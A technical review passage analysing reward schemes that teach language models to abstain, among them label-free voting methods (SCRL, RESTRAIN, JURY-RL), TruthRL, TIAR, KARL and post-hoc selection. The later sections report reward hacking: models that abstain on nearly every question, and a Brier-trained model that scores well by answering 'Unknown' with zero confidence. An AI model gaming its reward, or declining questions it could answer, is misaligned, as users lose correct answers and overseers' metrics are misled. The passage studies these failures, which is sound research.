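$$R_i = p(a_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = y^+] + (p(a_i) - 0.125)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i \in N^-] - 0.1\,(\bar H(a_i) - \bar H)$$

In the telephone group, "1912" has only 31% of the votes, so no answer counts as correct. "I don't know" has 25%, too large a share for a negative label, so it receives only the entropy term. If all the rollouts have the same entropy, that term is zero and each of the seven stray years receives −0.0625. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation then gives each abstention an advantage of +0.88. Each "1912" also gets +0.88, even though the program did not label it correct, because its reward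 of zero is above the group's average.

The entropy term can reverse the result for abstentions. Suppose abstentions have an entropy of 0.67 nats and every answer that gives a year has an entropy of 0.25, close to the values Gu and colleagues measured on their geometry question. The stray years then no longer get the negative label, and rewards differ only because of the entropy term. Each abstention gets −1.73, which is worse than under a plain vote. The term's small coefficient of 0.1 doesn't reduce this penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient when nothing else varies.

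SCRL can also withhold the reward from abstention when it is the most common answer. If six rollouts answer "I don't know" and five answer "1912", the lead is too small, so neither answer counts as correct. With equal entropies, both get +0.67. But when a guess has a clear majority, SCRL behaves much like an ordinary vote. With eight votes for "1912", four abstentions and four stray years, each abstention gets −0.88, compared with −1.00 under the vote.

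*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes a softer approach. It treats each distinct answer in turn as correct, computes the advantages each time, and averages them with weights that depend on vote share. If the weights equal the vote shares, each abstention in the telephone group gets an average advantage of +0.11 and each "1912" gets +0.21. The method actually computes the weights by passing the shares through a bell-shaped function, which can make the weights either more or less unequal than the shares. Training starts to make abstention less likely once "1912" has more than about two and a half times the weight of abstention.

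Yu and colleagues add a harsher rule for very split votes. If the leading answer has fewer than a set number of votes, the program sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts the same penalty $\delta$ from every rollout's advantage. The rule treats all the responses as wrong, so an honest "I don't know" gets $-\delta$ along with the guesses. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, this uniform penalty lowers an answer's score when the answer comes up more often than expected from its probability, and raises the score when it comes up less often. These changes average to zero, so the penalty gives abstention no advantage over guessing.

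The program also multiplies each prompt's update by a weight based on how much the original model's rollouts agreed. It computes this weight once, before training, so agreement that training creates can't inflate it. Questions that initially drew scattered guesses have less influence throughout training, which reduces any penalty or reward for abstaining on them equally.

### A proof instead of a majority

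*JURY-RL* (April 2026) rewards the leading answer only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0, so a minority abstention earns 0, as it would under gold labels. If the proof fails, perhaps because the prover ran out of time, a fallback reward called ResZero penalises the leading answer and favours the more popular of the others.

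Let $\alpha$ be the leading answer's vote share and $c$ a positive constant. For each rollout outside the majority, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the other rollouts outside the majority that gave the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these fractions. The rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{outside the majority} \\ -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{in the majority} \end{cases}$$

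Lean can't verify when a village got its telephone, so the telephone question would always trigger the fallback. Among the rollouts outside the majority, each abstention agrees with three of the ten others, and each stray year agrees with none. With $c = 1$, the advantage is +1.05 for an abstention, +0.42 for a stray year and −1.44 for "1912". The abstention's advantage is positive for any positive $c$.

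But ResZero rewards the abstention for being the most popular alternative, regardless of its content. If four rollouts had agreed on "1908" instead, that answer would have received the same +1.05. If abstentions lead "1912" by six votes to five, each abstention gets −1.21 and each "1912" gets +1.16, because no proof can confirm "I don't know" as the answer.

The table compares the advantages in the original telephone group.

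| Reward | "1912" (5 rollouts) | "I don't know" (4) | Each stray year (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| SCRL, equal entropies | +0.88 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| SCRL, abstentions with higher entropy | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| RESTRAIN, weights equal to vote shares | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.21 |
| RESTRAIN, vote judged too split | $-\delta$ | $-\delta$ | $-\delta$ |
| JURY-RL without a proof, $c = 1$ | −1.44 | +1.05 | +0.42 |

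Most of these rewards remove the penalty for abstaining in at least some split votes. None rewards an abstention on the grounds that the model lacks the answer. A program that withheld the reward completely, with no negative labels or fallback, would give all 16 rollouts an advantage of zero. The model would still abstain a quarter of the time and answer "1912" nearly a third of the time, and a model that never abstained would not learn to.

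Withholding also shifts training toward the prompts that still earn a full reward, where one answer is clearly the most common. On answerable questions, that answer is usually a guess or correct, so abstentions still earn less. This can make the model abstain less on other questions too, because they share parameters. The published accuracy scores don't show whether this happens, because they give no credit for a justified "I don't know". On six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% after RESTRAIN training, compared with 42.2% after TTRL and 51.4% after gold-label training.

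### Teaching abstention from the model's own confidence

Teaching a model to abstain requires some way of choosing the questions on which it should do so. Shi and colleagues used labelled unanswerable problems, and *KnowRL* used the model's votes on whether a task was feasible. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use the model's token probabilities instead, in four steps:

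1. The untrained model answers each training question once, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The program averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. For a chosen fraction of questions with the lowest averages, it sets the target response to "I'm not sure." For the rest, the target is the model's own answer.
4. It fine-tunes the model to reproduce these targets.

Because this is supervised fine-tuning, it can teach a model to abstain even if the model never did so before, which an agreement reward can't do. The average log-probability also works better for these short answers than it would as a reward for long responses, because an uncertain name or date makes up much of a short answer. Across six models, a right answer had a higher average log-probability than a wrong one 73% to 86% of the time.

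Asaria and colleagues trained the models on 700 trivia questions and tested them on 700 others about different people, places and things. For comparison, they used the known answers to train a second version of each model to abstain on questions the model had answered incorrectly. They then adjusted the label-free version to answer about as many questions as the labelled one. The table shows the percentage of answers that a separate model judged wrong and the percentage of questions that the label-free version answered.

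| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Questions answered, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

The confidence intervals for the two trained versions overlapped on every model. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that this is a failure to detect a difference, which doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. They trained each version only once, and the small remaining differences in answer rate may have favoured the label-free version. Still, coming this close is a good result for a method that needs no correct answers.

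Both versions lost many correct answers. When the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered every question, it got about 56% right and 45% wrong. After label-free training, it got about 32% right and 6% wrong. Qwen3-4B's share of right answers fell from 34% to 7%. A control that trained the models harder on their low-confidence answers didn't reduce errors, so the drop in errors seems to come from declining to answer those questions.

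The method can't catch answers that are wrong but confident. It uses the model's own mistake as the target and trains the model to repeat it. Asaria and colleagues report that such answers made up 36% of all items. That figure can't come from the settings in the table, where the models answered only 2% to 7% of all questions wrongly, so it probably refers to a setting in which they answered far more often.

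Agreement training can produce this kind of item. Suppose a developer uses majority-vote rewards to raise the number of rollouts answering "1912" from 5 of 16 to 15, and then measures confidence. The confidence score will probably be high, and fine-tuning will reinforce "1912" again. If the developer measures confidence before the agreement training, the question is more likely to receive the target "I'm not sure". A later agreement reward could still train the model out of giving that answer.

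### A reward with three values

With correct answers available, a program can pay for abstention directly. Wei and colleagues did this in TruthRL (2025), which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the point at which abstaining becomes the better choice. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

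$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The expected reward for answering is negative when $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, is below one half, so a model that maximises expected reward should abstain on questions it would probably get wrong.

Under TruthRL, every guess in the telephone group earns −1 and every abstention earns 0, so each guess gets an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73. An ordinary gold-label reward would produce no update from this group. If a single guess had been right, TruthRL would still give each abstention +1.04, while ordinary gold labels would give it −0.26.

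Pan and colleagues want the strength of this push to depend on the question's difficulty, which they estimate from the fraction $\hat p$ of attempted answers that are correct. They define the value of abstaining as the loss avoided minus the gain forgone, or $1 - 2\hat p$. Using this value directly as the reward for abstaining would raise the group's mean reward on hard questions and weaken the signal for rare correct answers. In the telephone group with one correct year, that year's advantage would fall from +2.71 to +1.64.

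TIAR avoids this by first computing the ordinary TruthRL advantages, then adding $\lambda(1 - 2\hat p)$ only to those of the abstentions. With $\lambda = 1$ and one correct year among twelve guesses, the advantage of each abstention rises from +1.04 to +1.88, while that of the correct year stays at +2.71.

Pan and colleagues criticise TruthRL for fixing its threshold at 50% regardless of difficulty, but TIAR has the same threshold. TIAR's adjustment is positive when most attempts are wrong and negative when most are right. The original advantage already has the same sign as the adjustment in each case, so TIAR changes only the size of the advantage.

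TIAR's measured benefit was also small. After training on 656 questions, it had a better abstention F1 score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 *AbstentionBench* subsets, and average accuracy was almost the same. Both measures collapsed at a strength of $\lambda = 0.3$, but not at 0 or 0.5. Each setting had only one training run, so the pattern may be due as much to instability as to the method.

### Replacing the label with a vote

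A developer without correct answers could try to keep the three-valued reward and use the vote to decide which answers are right. Suppose only guesses can become the pseudo-label. A guess that matches the most common guess earns +1, any other guess earns −1, and an abstention earns 0. In the telephone group, the advantages are then +1.31 for "1912", +0.15 for an abstention and −1.02 for each stray year.

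This is better for abstention than an ordinary vote, but the break-even point now depends on how much the guesses agree. An abstention scores above the group average when the leading guess accounts for less than half of all guesses, as "1912" does with five of twelve (42%). The reward therefore favours abstention when the model's guesses scatter and penalises it when they agree, whether or not the shared guess is right.

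Abstention's advantage is temporary, because the reward also makes the guesses agree. Under the update formula from He and colleagues, with $\beta = 1$ and the reward held fixed for one round, "1912" would rise from 31% to 67% of responses, while abstentions would fall from 25% to 20%. With smaller updates, abstention would gain a little at first, but "1912" would gain faster. Once "1912" makes up more than half of the guesses, every further vote makes abstention less likely, even though the model still has no evidence about the telephone.

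TIAR's adjustment would change in the same way. At the start, the estimated success rate would be 42%, so TIAR would add 0.17 to each abstention's advantage. After the full round, 84% of the guesses would agree. Treating that agreement as correctness would make the question appear to have become easy, so TIAR would subtract 0.68 instead.

### Models that stop answering

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain on nearly everything. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real search queries with known answers. Abstentions soon disappeared when they rewarded only correct answers. With TruthRL's three reward values, abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell, and models often ended up abstaining on every question.

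They trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. In such a group, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever their reward is higher than the reward for an error, however small the difference. Once every rollout abstains, the model stops learning, just as it does when a majority vote has settled on one answer for every question.

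KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. If at least one is correct, abstentions and wrong answers both receive −1. Early in training, KARL also uses an ordinary correct-or-not reward on part of the data, so that not every group without a correct answer trains the model to abstain.

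The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the search queries, as percentages of all questions. TruthRL didn't collapse completely in this comparison, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 83% of the questions after the same training and got only 11.9% right.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
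| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL kept more correct answers and made more errors. This may be partly because one lucky guess is enough to mark a question as answerable. If each of 16 guesses has a 5% chance of being right, at least one will be right 56% of the time, and KARL would then penalise any abstentions in the group. KARL also needs the correct answer to determine whether any rollout succeeded. A vote can't replace the correct answer, because it always makes at least one rollout appear to have succeeded.

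### Why an anchor doesn't prevent the collapse

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and might expect it to keep the model answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why this penalty can fail. In their simplified model, an adjustable number $v$ sets the probability of answering to $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$, and the original model has the value $v_0$. For a question with a probability $q$ of a correct answer, the gradient that changes $v$ is

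$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the expected score for answering, and the last is the pull back towards the original model. The factor $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both. It equals 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model stops answering, this factor weakens the pull that should restore its answers.

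This doesn't by itself explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows. Che and colleagues show that with a separate $v$ for each question, the model would settle close to the right decision on each. The collapse also requires that questions share parameters and that answering everything loses points on average. The losses on difficult questions then lower the tendency to answer easy ones too. As the model stops answering, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training log shows an improvement.

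Group-relative advantages add a further distortion. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers. That answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose for wrong answers. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but training in these groups favours answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

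In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty took fewer than ten training steps to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and later began to recover. The formal results fit these observations, but they don't prove that ordinary language models must collapse. Che and colleagues say their main theorem doesn't cover standard transformers, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to say.

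The proposed fix is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers afterwards. Because the model can't abstain during training, abstention can't become its default response.

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence would bring the collapse back. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence $c$ and the outcome. A right answer scores $-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence averages −0.09. It can score 0, the maximum, by giving answers that are reliably wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

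Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 95.4% accuracy on easy BigMath problems after training for correctness alone, but only 0.03% after training on the Brier score. A logarithmic confidence reward had the same effect. By the end of training, the model's responses included "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding 1 point for a correct answer restored accuracy to 95.3%, because a model that reports its confidence honestly then earns an average reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of being right, and this always rises with $p$.

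Tan and colleagues also doubled the weight of the Brier term, which makes the average reward for an honest report $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$, the chance of being correct, is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of the HotpotQA reading questions with some sources removed, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. On another mathematics dataset, accuracy fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty with the same reward.

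### Deciding after the model has answered

A developer can also leave abstention out of training. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model only to answer correctly and use a separate confidence score to decide which answers to show. They call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Raising the minimum score makes the system abstain more often without retraining the model.

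To compare this fairly with a model trained to abstain, they set the threshold so that both systems answer the same fraction of questions. They then separate two reasons why one system might make fewer errors. Let $r_0$ be the original model's error rate, $c$ the fraction of questions answered, $G_{\text{ans}}$ the net number of answers corrected as a share of those shown, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ the fraction of abstentions that replaced an originally wrong answer. The error rate among the answers shown is

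$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the system withholds 40 answers, 30 of which would have been wrong. That would leave 10 errors among the 60 questions it still answers, but training also corrects a net five of them, so the error rate is 5 in 60, or 8.3%.

By this accounting, TruthRL's advantage came mainly from better answers. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions replaced wrong answers. A semantic entropy threshold applied to the model before any such training did about as well, at 84.6%. An ordinary log-probability threshold reached only 59.5%, so the choice of confidence score matters a good deal.

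TAPS combines an accuracy-trained model with a probe of the model's internal activity. At the same answer rates, TAPS's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, and TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This lead is modest, but TAPS also lets users choose any answer rate, whereas TruthRL's rate barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

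The confidence score can also come from the model's own statements. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier rewards push stated confidence towards 0 or 1, which leaves many answers tied at the top. If a few of these tied answers are wrong, it is impossible to select a reliable subset. Their method, CARE, pools answers to different questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the cutoff that would keep errors within each of several limits. It then rewards right answers for being above each cutoff and wrong answers for being below it.

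On three mathematics test sets, CARE could answer 42.4% of questions on average while keeping errors to 5%. An earlier method that rewards each confidence statement separately could answer only 0.8%, although both models were right on 73.1% of questions overall. A separate classifier had already reached 33.6%, so much of this ability was available without training the model to state its confidence. These figures use the cutoff that worked best on the test questions, chosen using their correct answers. A developer would have to choose the cutoff on other questions, so the error rate in use might be higher than 5%.

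Both TAPS and CARE rely on gold labels. If a majority vote supplied the labels instead, the confidence score would be trained to predict agreement rather than correctness. A model that gave "1912" in 15 of 16 rollouts could report 94% confidence and receive a nearly perfect score. Zhang and colleagues found that the probe could be refitted after accuracy training with little loss, but with majority-vote labels even the probe would learn to recognise popular answers.

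A confidence threshold could still work with agreement training if confidence were measured on the model before that training. But a rule requiring half of the earlier model's rollouts to agree would withhold correct answers that the earlier model rarely produced, including some that training had made more common.
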